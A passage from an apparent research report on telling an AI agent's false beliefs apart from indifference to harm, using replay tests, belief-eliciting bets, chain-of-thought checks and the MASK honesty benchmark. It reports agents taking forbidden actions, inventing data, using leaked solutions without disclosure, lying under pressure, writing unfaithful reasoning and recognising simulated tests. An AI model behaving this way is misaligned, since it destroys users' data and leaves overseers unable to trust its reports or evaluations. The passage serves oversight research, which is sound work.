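- The person doesn't move.

Two of these assumptions state that the robot's beliefs are true. The proof can't establish that, but it gives engineers an explicit list of beliefs to check by other means, which most compliance tests don't provide.

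Engineers have applied the method to rules written for people. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a project that encoded the UK's Rules of the Air and verified that the agent making the decisions always obeyed them. An agent that was wrong about another aircraft's position could still follow the rule for the situation it believed it was in. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends such proofs and gives the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A language model keeps no explicit list of beliefs for a model checker to read, so testers can't use this method on it directly.

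### Correct actions from a wrong picture

Running many scenarios will not expose an agent's false belief unless they include a case in which the belief changes what the agent does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

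Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan. They trained models to continue sequences containing a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". A move is legal if a street leads that way from the current intersection, so legality serves as the rule. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

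Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two series of moves end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are valid after both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the random-walks model scored 0.50 and the others scored 0.10 or less. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walks model's routes contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because adding them at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

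They also forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen move with the legal move it rated least likely. With no detours, the shortest-routes model produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when 1 move in 100 was a detour and to 6 per cent when 1 in 10 was. A test without detours would have missed this drop. The random-walks model did far better, producing valid routes about half the time even when three moves in four were detours.

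Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from having recovered the true map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) overturned this conclusion for the random-walks model. The model's internal activations represented Manhattan's intersections and streets accurately, and when the researchers edited its representation of its current position, its next move usually changed to suit the new position. The model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, particularly when it had made many moves and was still far from its destination. The impossible street map came from these errors about position, so it did not show what the model had learned about the streets.

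These location errors also show how a test of rule-following can miss a false belief. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model represents intersections similarly if they allow the same moves. When it mistakes one intersection for another, the two usually allow the same moves, so its next move is still legal, and the model is often right about its location again soon afterwards. A judge checking only for illegal moves would record no error, even though the model was wrong about where it was.

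The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the current intersection from these models' internal activity for only about 13 to 17 per cent of intersections, compared with over 99 per cent for the random-walks model. Failing to find a good map inside a model doesn't prove that it has none, but these models also broke down when they had to take detours. They therefore provide better evidence than the strange street map does that a system can act correctly with a poor picture of its surroundings.

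In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for the same problem in physics. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that would reproduce its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five formulas were nonsensical. Three left out the distance between the planet and its sun, although the force depends on that distance in Newton's law.

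Vafa and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The researchers suggest that the models had recovered just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with gravity partly to the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols and so gave the model no indication of which positions were close together. When the researchers used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited the model to the planet's most recent positions, it learned to represent forces. When they let it use a long history, it predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to past positions, so it could follow a planet successfully without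 representing the force that kept the planet in orbit.

These models were all much smaller than the ones behind today's agents, and each was trained for a single narrow purpose, so the experiments don't show how often agents in actual use have false beliefs. But they show that a long series of correct actions is weak evidence of correct beliefs when the tests leave out the cases where a false belief would change what the agent does. For example, if every note in the storage agent's test scenarios is accurate, an agent that trusts all notes will pass every test.

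### One action with two explanations

Sometimes a false belief does lead to a harmful action and the judge records a violation. But the action alone doesn't show that a false belief caused it. Suppose an agent gains B by acting on a target, such as a database it could wipe to finish its task. If the target is real, the action does harm to which the agent assigns a cost C. If the target is a test copy, there is no harm. The agent's credence that the target is real is p, so the expected value of acting is

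p(B − C) + (1 − p)B = B − pC.

If leaving the target alone is worth 0, the agent acts whenever B is greater than pC. The table shows two agents that make the same choice when B = 1.

| | Credence that the target is real (p) | Cost assigned to the harm (C) | Expected cost (pC) | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that thinks the target is a test copy | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Agent that cares little about the harm | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

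If the target is real, the first agent is mistaken and the second is not, but a compliance test gives both the same verdict.

Observing more choices may not help. Suppose a tester offers the agent smaller and smaller gains and finds that it stops acting when B falls below 0.40, which means that pC is 0.40. A credence of 0.02 and a cost of 20 would explain this, but so would a credence of 0.90 and a cost of about 0.44. The tester can learn only the product of the two numbers by varying the gain. To separate them, the tester has to change p while keeping C fixed, for example by giving the agent new evidence about whether the target is real.

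Economists face a similar difficulty, which they call the problem of state-dependent utility. They traditionally measure a person's beliefs through bets. If someone will pay up to 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, economists usually infer that the person's credence in rain is 0.7. But this assumes that a pound is worth the same to them whether or not it rains. An ice-cream seller earns less on wet days and may value a pound more then, so they might pay 70 pence even if their credence is lower. Expected-value calculations multiply the probability of each state by the value of the outcome in that state, so an observer can assume a higher probability and a lower value, or the reverse, and still predict the same choice.

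Offering an AI agent a bet could also mislead a tester about what the agent believes. Suppose the agent cares about its score only when it is being tested, and the tester offers it points if the server turns out to be real. The agent would receive the points only if it wasn't being tested, in which case it wouldn't care about them. It would therefore refuse to give up anything of value for the bet, even if it were 90% confident that the server was real, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it thought the server was fake. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution to this problem has to draw on preferences that go beyond choices.

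In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. They explain a person's behaviour using a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains the person's biases and other limitations, including those that lead to false beliefs. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

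Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent wants nothing and merely follows a fixed pattern, or that it wants to do whatever it does. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is about as simple. For example, if an agent carefully protects its files, an observer could suppose that it wants to destroy them and always chooses the worst way to do so. The argument that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is partly informal, because "sensible" has no precise definition.

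The observer therefore has to assume things that behaviour can't show, such as that the agent generally chooses actions it expects to serve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another's motives, and conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind. The formula B − pC also relies on such an assumption. An investigator of an AI agent also has evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, because a developer can examine the model's internal activations.

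### Rules that require the agent to check

One reply is that the storage agent only needed a better rule, such as "verify that another copy exists before deleting". Under that rule, the agent would have checked the other disk and found it empty.

Rules like this are worth having because they turn part of the question about belief into a question about conduct. A judge can see from the transcript whether the agent carried out the check and, if it didn't, can record a violation without knowing whether the copies existed. The judge can therefore also catch an agent that deletes files without checking and happens to be right that copies exist.

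But an agent can carry out a check and still reach the wrong answer. It might look in a backup catalogue that nobody updated after the technician wiped the disk, or the technician might wipe the disk just after the check. In both cases, the transcript shows that the agent followed the rule. The rescue robot with the faulty sensor also checked every square. Agents also sometimes misread the result of a check that works properly, as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested mishandled explicit error messages.

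A rule also has to specify what to verify, and its writer will tend to list facts that already seem doubtful. The operators at Moerdijk, for example, would have had no reason to list the catalyst. An agent told to verify everything would have no time for its task, and would still have to decide which sources to trust.

Checks help least when the agent is wrong about its situation as a whole. An agent that believes a real server is part of a simulation can interpret a directory of customer names as realistic test data. It might check every file, record every result and remain just as convinced that its actions have no real effects.

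Engineers can instead take the decision away from the agent. They might configure the server to block any deletion until a separate program has found a matching copy on another disk. This would protect the records whatever the agent believed, as long as the program worked and nobody wiped the other disk afterwards. But this kind of safeguard protects only against mistakes the engineers anticipated.

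### What outcome tests overlook

A test that checks only the result would fail the storage agent, because the records are gone. But it can also pass an agent that broke the rules while getting the right result. To measure how often this happened on τ-bench, Cao and colleagues compared the benchmark's own success rate with a stricter one, which counted a task as a success only if the agent also avoided all four procedural failures, followed the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

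| Agent | Task | Success on the benchmark | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes involved at least one violation. The researchers checked all 131 such cases in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them. In the shop tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi on the benchmark's measure but worse once violations were counted.

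GPT-5's most common violation was taking actions that the policy forbade, Kimi's was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was misreporting data, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds. Some of these misstatements may have expressed false beliefs, and others may have had no influence on what the agent did, but the audit records both as the same failure.

The benchmark counted some tasks as successes by accident. The simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out.

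Using both kinds of test is better than using either alone. The storage agent would pass the compliance test and fail the outcome test, so an investigator would know that something needs explaining. But the results wouldn't show whether the agent was mistaken about the copies or didn't care about losing them.

An agent that passes both tests may still have reached the right result through bad reasoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect this, and suggest recording the agent's reasoning along with its actions. If the technician had not wiped the other disk, the storage agent would have passed both tests, even though its trust in the note would have been just as misplaced.

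## Inferring beliefs by changing the agent's circumstances

A tester can infer from an agent's choice only that the gain B is greater than the expected harm pC, where p is the agent's credence that the target is real and C is how bad it considers the harm. To learn p, the tester has to change something and see how the agent responds. This is easier with an AI agent than with a person, because a person remembers the last question and may guess the purpose of the next one. A tester can restore many copies of a language-model agent to the same state and give each copy different evidence, stakes or goals.

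### Ramsey's bets

Frank Ramsey (1931) proposed in *Truth and probability* that a person's credence be measured by the bets they would accept. Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that Ramsey thought partial belief was one of the causes of action, and that the concept of partial belief would stay vague until someone specified how to measure it.

Ramsey measured the stakes by how much the person values them, because an extra pound may matter more to one person than to another. The method therefore has to measure values before it can measure credences. It starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral. The person chooses between two bets. One pays a good prize on heads and a poor prize on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If the prizes have values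 U₁ and U₂ and the person doesn't mind which bet they get, then

U₁P + U₂(1 − P) = U₂P + U₁(1 − P).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows that P must be 0.5, since U₁ and U₂ differ. The coin can now be used to measure how much the person values other outcomes. If the person is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss for two others, the guaranteed outcome lies halfway between those two in value. Repeating this with new outcomes builds a scale.

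The tester can then use this scale to measure credence in other propositions. Suppose a person is indifferent between an outcome worth c and a bet worth a if it rains and b if it doesn't. Their credence in rain is then (c − b)/(a − b). If a is 100, b is 0 and c is 70, the credence is 0.7.

### Separating the two agents

The previous section compared two agents that both act against a target when B = 1. One thinks the target is probably a test copy (p = 0.02, C = 20), and the other thinks it is probably real but cares little about the harm (p = 0.90, C = 0.4). Suppose a tester gives each agent evidence that raises its credence that the target is real to 0.95. For the agent with C = 20, the expected harm, weighted by how much the agent cares about it (pC), rises from 0.40 to 19, so it stops. For the agent with C = 0.4, pC rises only from 0.36 to 0.38, so it continues.

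The mistaken agent would stop long before its credence reached 0.95. Its break-even credence is B/C, or 0.05, and a clue about 2.6 times as likely to appear on a real system as on a test copy would raise its credence from 0.02 to that level. The indifferent agent has no break-even point, because acting would be worth 0.6 to it even if it were certain that the target was real. A tester can find out roughly where an agent stops, or whether it stops at all, by presenting evidence in small steps.

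This assumes that the evidence changes the agent's credence. An agent with C = 20 might interpret each sign of a real system as a realistic detail of a simulation. Its credence that the system is real would stay at 0.02, and it would keep acting, just like the agent that doesn't care. The overconfident models that Xu and colleagues tested behaved much like this. They kept choosing deception even though they lost almost every time.

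The tester therefore needs some other sign of whether the agent's credence changed. The tester can ask the agent, or add a harmless choice that depends on the same fact. Suppose the agent has two tools for reading the server's clock, one that works only on real servers and one that works only on test copies. An agent that attacks the server while using the tool for real servers is acting as though the server is real.

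Changing the agent's goal can also help show what it believes. If the storage agent's new job is to list every file that exists in only one place, its goal no longer gives it a reason to assume that the customer records are duplicates. If the agent leaves the records off the list, it probably believes that copies exist.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

A belief should influence more than one choice, so Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, z, could account for a language model's answers to 16 questions about the same case.

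The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second set came from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The third set described social-science experiments, and the model predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

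One of the 16 prompts asked for a probability as a number. Two offered five answers to choose from, such as a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways:

| Minimum probability for screening | Cost of missing a case, relative to a needless screening | Gain from a winning bet, for each point at risk |
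|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

Anyone who maximises expected value should make the same decision in all three versions in a row. If a model screens a patient at the 10 per cent threshold but not at the 20 per cent threshold, its credence should lie between 10 and 20 per cent. It should then accept the bet that wins 9 points and refuse the one that wins 4. These prompts also avoid the difficulty of separating p from C, because they specify the costs. The model's decisions reveal its credence to the extent that it adopts those costs as its own.

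Smolin and Wilder allowed for some randomness in the answers. For each yes-or-no prompt j, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The value of z differs from case to case, while αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and stay the same across cases. Together they set the threshold, meaning the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The slope βⱼ determines how sharply its answers change there. For example, α = 2.2 and β = 1 put the threshold at about 10 per cent, and a model with z = 0.3 says yes 79 per cent of the time. With α = 11 and β = 5 the threshold is the same, but the model says yes more than 99 per cent of the time.

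The condition that βⱼ is positive, called monotonicity, means that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without such a restriction, the test would prove little, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers. To give z the scale of a probability, the researchers also required the model's numerical answers to average z.

They estimated the settings for each prompt on one group of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored far lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead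 of one made almost no difference.

For the most capable models, z also predicted answers for a prompt type or domain that the researchers had left out when estimating the settings. Presentation affected weaker models more. They often said yes only at a higher probability if the prompt described the decision as a bet. For the best models, the single numerical answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for that number is a good way to get a quick estimate of such a model's credence.

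z can still be inaccurate, because Smolin and Wilder fitted it to the model's own answers without using the patients' actual diagnoses. A model that wrongly gives a sick patient a 3 per cent chance of disease can be consistent across all 16 prompts. Leaving out the diagnoses helps in detecting false beliefs, because researchers can establish what the model believes before checking whether it is true.

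The experiment involved single decisions with no lasting consequences, and a model that answers consistently in that setting may be less consistent after working on a task for several hours. Real incidents also lack stated costs, so an investigator has to find out how much the agent cares about the harm.

### Recovering a whole model of the environment

An agent's choices can also reveal its beliefs about what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's action, given its goal and what has happened so far. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't work out both an agent's goals and its limitations from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem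 because the tester sets the goals.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a copy command succeeds, according to the agent's policy. The tester has the agent run the command 100 times, with a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by finishing with at most k successes or with more than k. The agent's first action must commit it to one of these. When k is low, "more than k" is the better bet. The tester raises k one step at a time, asking for the agent's first action at each value, until the agent switches to "at most k".

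If k* is the value at which the agent switches and m is the number of attempts, the estimated probability of success is

P̂ = (k* − ½)/m.

If the command works 70 per cent of the time, a perfect agent switches at k = 70, which gives an estimate of 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every action, starting state and outcome recovers the full set of probabilities.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a shortfall δ. For every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error is then at most

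|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability and n is the number of steps in the goal, counted as 2m + 1. With 100 attempts, P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. Even if the agent does only half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.065. Longer goals shrink the error because an agent needs more accurate probabilities to choose well between them.

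The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its probabilities do not change. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that aims only at the immediate next state, even if it always picks the best action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work.

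The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on competence. The procedure still worked well, with an average error in the recovered probabilities of 0.17 for the least-trained agents on short goals and about 0.03 for the best-trained agents on long ones.

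As it stands, the theorem can't be used to detect false beliefs, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. An agent that was badly wrong about the copy command would fail at many of the goals that depend on it. But Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent's choices are close to optimal under its own model of the environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An agent that thinks the copy command works 97 per cent of the time would switch at k = 97, and comparing that with the true rate of 70 per cent would reveal the error.

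The variant works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. If it secretly preferred the copies to fail, it would switch too early and appear to think the command is unreliable. The original theorem also doesn't cover hidden facts, such as whether a disk that the agent hasn't looked at is empty. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment, and needs only goals built from two different subgoals. Nobody is likely to use this method soon to map a working agent's beliefs about a company's network, because estimating each probability takes a series of questions and the number of possible states is enormous.

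### Replaying a recorded run

After an accident, an investigator usually wants to know what the agent believed about one thing at one moment. A replay test can address this directly by giving a copy of the model the same transcript. Because the model's weights are fixed, the copy starts from almost exactly the position the original agent was in. The investigator can then change one circumstance and see what the copy does.

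For the storage agent, a replay test would go as follows.

1. Choose a point in the transcript before the deletion. It should also come before the agent writes that the files are duplicates, because otherwise every copy will start with that conclusion already in front of it.
2. Edit one piece of evidence. For example, add a line to the directory listing showing that the other disk was wiped on Tuesday.
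3. Run the agent many times from the edited transcript, and as many times from the original.
4. Compare how often it deletes the files.

If the agent deletes the files in 50 of 100 runs from the original transcript and 44 of 100 from the edited one, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall from 80 to 20 is very unlikely to be. A result of zero in a small sample also needs care, because an agent that never stops in 25 runs could still have a true stopping rate as high as 11 per cent.

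Investigators of the 2026 Claude incidents relied heavily on such tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran theirs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and reported them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the software's summary of the agent's earlier work, adding information as if the agent had already come across it. They then let some copies continue the task for up to 50 turns and asked others direct questions about the situation. Because the copies shared a starting point, the investigators could compare what the model did with what it said it believed.

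An investigator can also replace one of the agent's actions without changing the evidence. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this method to score reviewers who diagnose failed runs. The reviewer names one step and a different command to run there. The software restores the environment to its exact state before that step, runs the new command and shows the agent the result. The agent then continues on its own, and the reviewer's score is the share of repeated runs in which the agent completes the task correctly. With the storage agent, the investigator could replace the deletion with a command that lists the other disk. The agent would then see a real empty listing, so the investigator wouldn't have to invent any evidence.

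### Interpreting the results

To interpret a replay, the investigator needs to know both what the agent did and whether it accepted the new evidence. The table shows what different results would suggest if the edit revealed that the other disk was empty.

| Does the agent accept that no copies exist? | Deletions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fall sharply | The agent deleted the files because it falsely believed that copies existed |
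| Yes | Stay the same | The agent would have deleted the files whatever it believed about copies |
| No | Stay the same | The evidence was too weak, or the agent explained it away |
| No | Fall sharply | The edit changed something else, or raised a doubt that the agent didn't report |

If the agent doesn't accept the evidence and carries on, the investigator can repeat the test with stronger evidence, ending with a plain statement of the fact. Showing the same evidence to a copy that has no task to finish also helps. If that copy concludes that the disk is empty and the working agent doesn't, the agent was able to understand the evidence, but something about its task or its earlier work affected its interpretation. This would be a sign of biased reasoning, in which an agent interprets evidence in whatever way favours carrying on.

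Further edits can guard against false conclusions. Adding an irrelevant line of the same length to the directory listing shows whether any change would have made the agent hesitate. An edit in the opposite direction, such as adding a log of a successful backup, should make the agent delete more often if its belief about copies affects its decision.

A partial fall in the deletion rate, say from 90 per cent to 50, has at least two explanations. The agent may have accepted the evidence in about half the runs and stopped in those, or it may have accepted the evidence every time and stopped only sometimes. In the first case, better evidence would have prevented more deletions. In the second, the agent often went ahead knowing that it was destroying the only copies. Sorting the runs by whether the agent accepted the evidence distinguishes the two cases.

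### How replays can mislead

An agent may notice that someone has altered its transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions a model answered consistently, then inserted text in the model's own voice supporting the opposite answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, it recognised 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

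A model may also resist an edit without recognising it. In 28 per cent of cases where Wang and colleagues invented an earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed the answer as its own but still returned to its usual preference. An agent's failure to remark on an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit worked. Small technical flaws can also reveal edits. Testing software had added hidden tags to some transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages.

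These insertions all imitated the model's own writing. The agent is probably less likely to notice a change to a file or a command's output, since it didn't write that text and can't compare it with its own style. But the new text still has to agree with the rest of the transcript. A listing that shows an empty disk will look odd if the agent read a file from that disk ten minutes earlier.

The agent's earlier actions can also influence what it does in a replay. If the replay starts after the agent has deleted 60 of the 80 files, the agent may keep deleting simply because the transcript is a record of deleting files. Anthropic found evidence of this in its 2026 assessment of the incidents. A reminder of the task's limits stopped one model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing in the transcript, but 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Starting the replay sooner reduces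 the problem but gives the runs more time to diverge, so many may never reach the decision under investigation.

Investigators also can't safely reconnect an agent to the systems it harmed, so Järviniemi and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the agent's commands, using information from the original transcripts. If the invented results are unconvincing, the agent may realise that its actions have no real effects. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported in April that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish the institute's simulated runs from real use. By November, Järviniemi and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

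This matters most when the belief is that a real system is simulated. In a replay with invented results, the system really is simulated, so an agent that says so is right. The replay can show how the agent responds to particular clues, but an agent that goes ahead might do so because it detected the simulation. The storage agent's mistake is easier to study because an investigator can set up two real disks, leave one empty and let the agent delete worthless files that look like customer records.

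Finally, the agent may care about something other than the fact the investigator meant to change. Suppose the edit is a message from the technician saying that the other disk has been wiped. The agent might stop deleting files because it now knows they are the only copies, or because the message shows that a person is watching. Ramsey avoided this confusion by starting with propositions that the person didn't care about, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, develops a version of the method that doesn't need them. In a replay, the investigator can separate the two explanations by sending some copies of the agent a message from the same technician about a broken printer. If those copies also stop deleting files, the news about the disk was not what stopped the others.

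## Asking the agent what it believes and keeping a record

Asking the storage agent whether the files have copies takes one message, while a replay test takes dozens of runs and a convincing copy of the server. Anyone can read the agent's answer. An agent may also mention a belief that nobody thought to test. If it writes "the note lists these as duplicates, so they are safe to delete", a reader knows to check the other disk. But what the agent writes is just another output of the model, and it may not match the belief that guides its actions.

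### Reading the chain of thought

Most agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, draws on everything in the agent's context, and reading it doesn't require asking a question that might change the agent's beliefs. The text is misleading if the agent leaves out something that influenced its choice or invents reasons for a choice it had already made.

Researchers test for omissions by planting an influence, such as a hint, in a model's prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the original design, in which Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured certain answers, for example by placing the correct answers to sample questions in a regular pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured ones, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Newer models, which developers train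 to reason at length, do better. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which the reasoning of three such models was much more faithful than that of ordinary models, though the researchers tried only one kind of hint. Even so, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

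Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports a similar test on coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files. Claude Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The test examined only the model's final message, so it doesn't show whether its reasoning mentioned the leak.

These rates measure how often a model discloses what influenced it, not how often it misstates its beliefs. A model that chooses an answer because of a hint may sincerely think the answer is right. Likewise, the storage agent might write that the files are duplicates, and believe it, without mentioning that it accepted the note so readily because it wanted to finish the job. Its chain of thought would report the belief correctly but leave out part of the reason the agent held it.

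Another approach is to alter the agent's reasoning and see whether its choice changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests that Lanham and colleagues developed. They would work as follows for the storage agent.

- **Early answering:** Make the agent choose before it has reasoned. If it still deletes the files, it may not have needed the reasoning.
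- **Adding mistakes:** Change "the note lists these as duplicates" to "the note lists these as originals". If the agent still deletes the files, that sentence probably didn't matter.
- **Paraphrasing:** Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The agent's choice should stay the same.
- **Filler:** Replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the agent still deletes the files, the content of the reasoning wasn't necessary.

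An agent can fail these tests and still have written down what it believed, since it may have formed the belief before it started writing. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a more useful test for an investigator. The investigator changes whatever the agent described as decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the storage agent writes that it acted because of the note, the investigator removes the note and runs the agent again. This is a replay test in which the investigator uses the agent's own explanation to choose the edit.

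Chains of thought could become less informative if models learn to control what they write in them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of the best at this among the models it had tested, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Stopping the agent to ask

An investigator can also pause the agent and ask what it believes. The answer depends on the question and on everything the agent has seen. The question can also change what the agent does next. For example, an agent asked whether copies of a file exist may search a disk it would otherwise have ignored. It is therefore safer to question a copy of the agent, as investigators of the 2026 Claude incidents did.

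The best questions to ask the agent are about the world, such as "Do these files have copies elsewhere?", which the agent can answer by considering only the files. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some philosophers think people work out what they believe in the same way, deciding whether they believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Smolin and Wilder found that asking for a probability also helps.

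The agent may think harder about the question than it did about the deletion. It might give a probability of 0.6 that copies exist, having just acted as though it were 0.97. The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Are you sure these files have copies?" suggests that they might not, while "Confirm that these files have copies" encourages the agent to say yes. Singh and colleagues found models so sensitive to wording that they ran each self-report test with two versions of the prompt.

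"Why did you delete the files?" is a harder question because the agent has to identify the cause of its own behaviour. People are often bad at this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. An agent questioned after an accident can read its own transcript and construct a plausible explanation, as an outsider could. "I trusted the note" might be true, but the agent could give that answer without remembering that it trusted the note.

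### Honesty and accuracy

An agent may also know the answer and give a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures how often models do this by comparing what they say under pressure with what they say when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a factual claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps.

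1. Ask the model about the claim in neutral terms three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, ask two related questions as well. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no clear belief.
2. In a separate conversation, give the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
3. Have another language model extract the position taken in each answer, then compare the positions. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, count it as a lie.

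The benchmark calculates accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. The table applies this distinction to the storage agent, in a case where no copies actually exist.

| | Agent reports that copies exist | Agent reports that no copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent believes that copies exist** | Honest report of a false belief | Lie that happens to be true |
| **Agent believes that no copies exist** | Lie that conceals a true belief | Honest report of a true belief |

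MASK can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake because it obtains the belief and the statement separately. But it can identify a false belief only because its designers already knew the facts. The storage agent would say that copies exist with or without pressure, and would answer related questions consistently. It would look honest, and only someone who knew that the technician had wiped the other disk could detect its error.

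In the original tests, the ten models in the main comparison had shares of lies ranging from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A single score for accuracy and honesty would have hidden this difference. The automated scoring agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of a sample of 150. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies agreed with their labels 84 per cent of the time.

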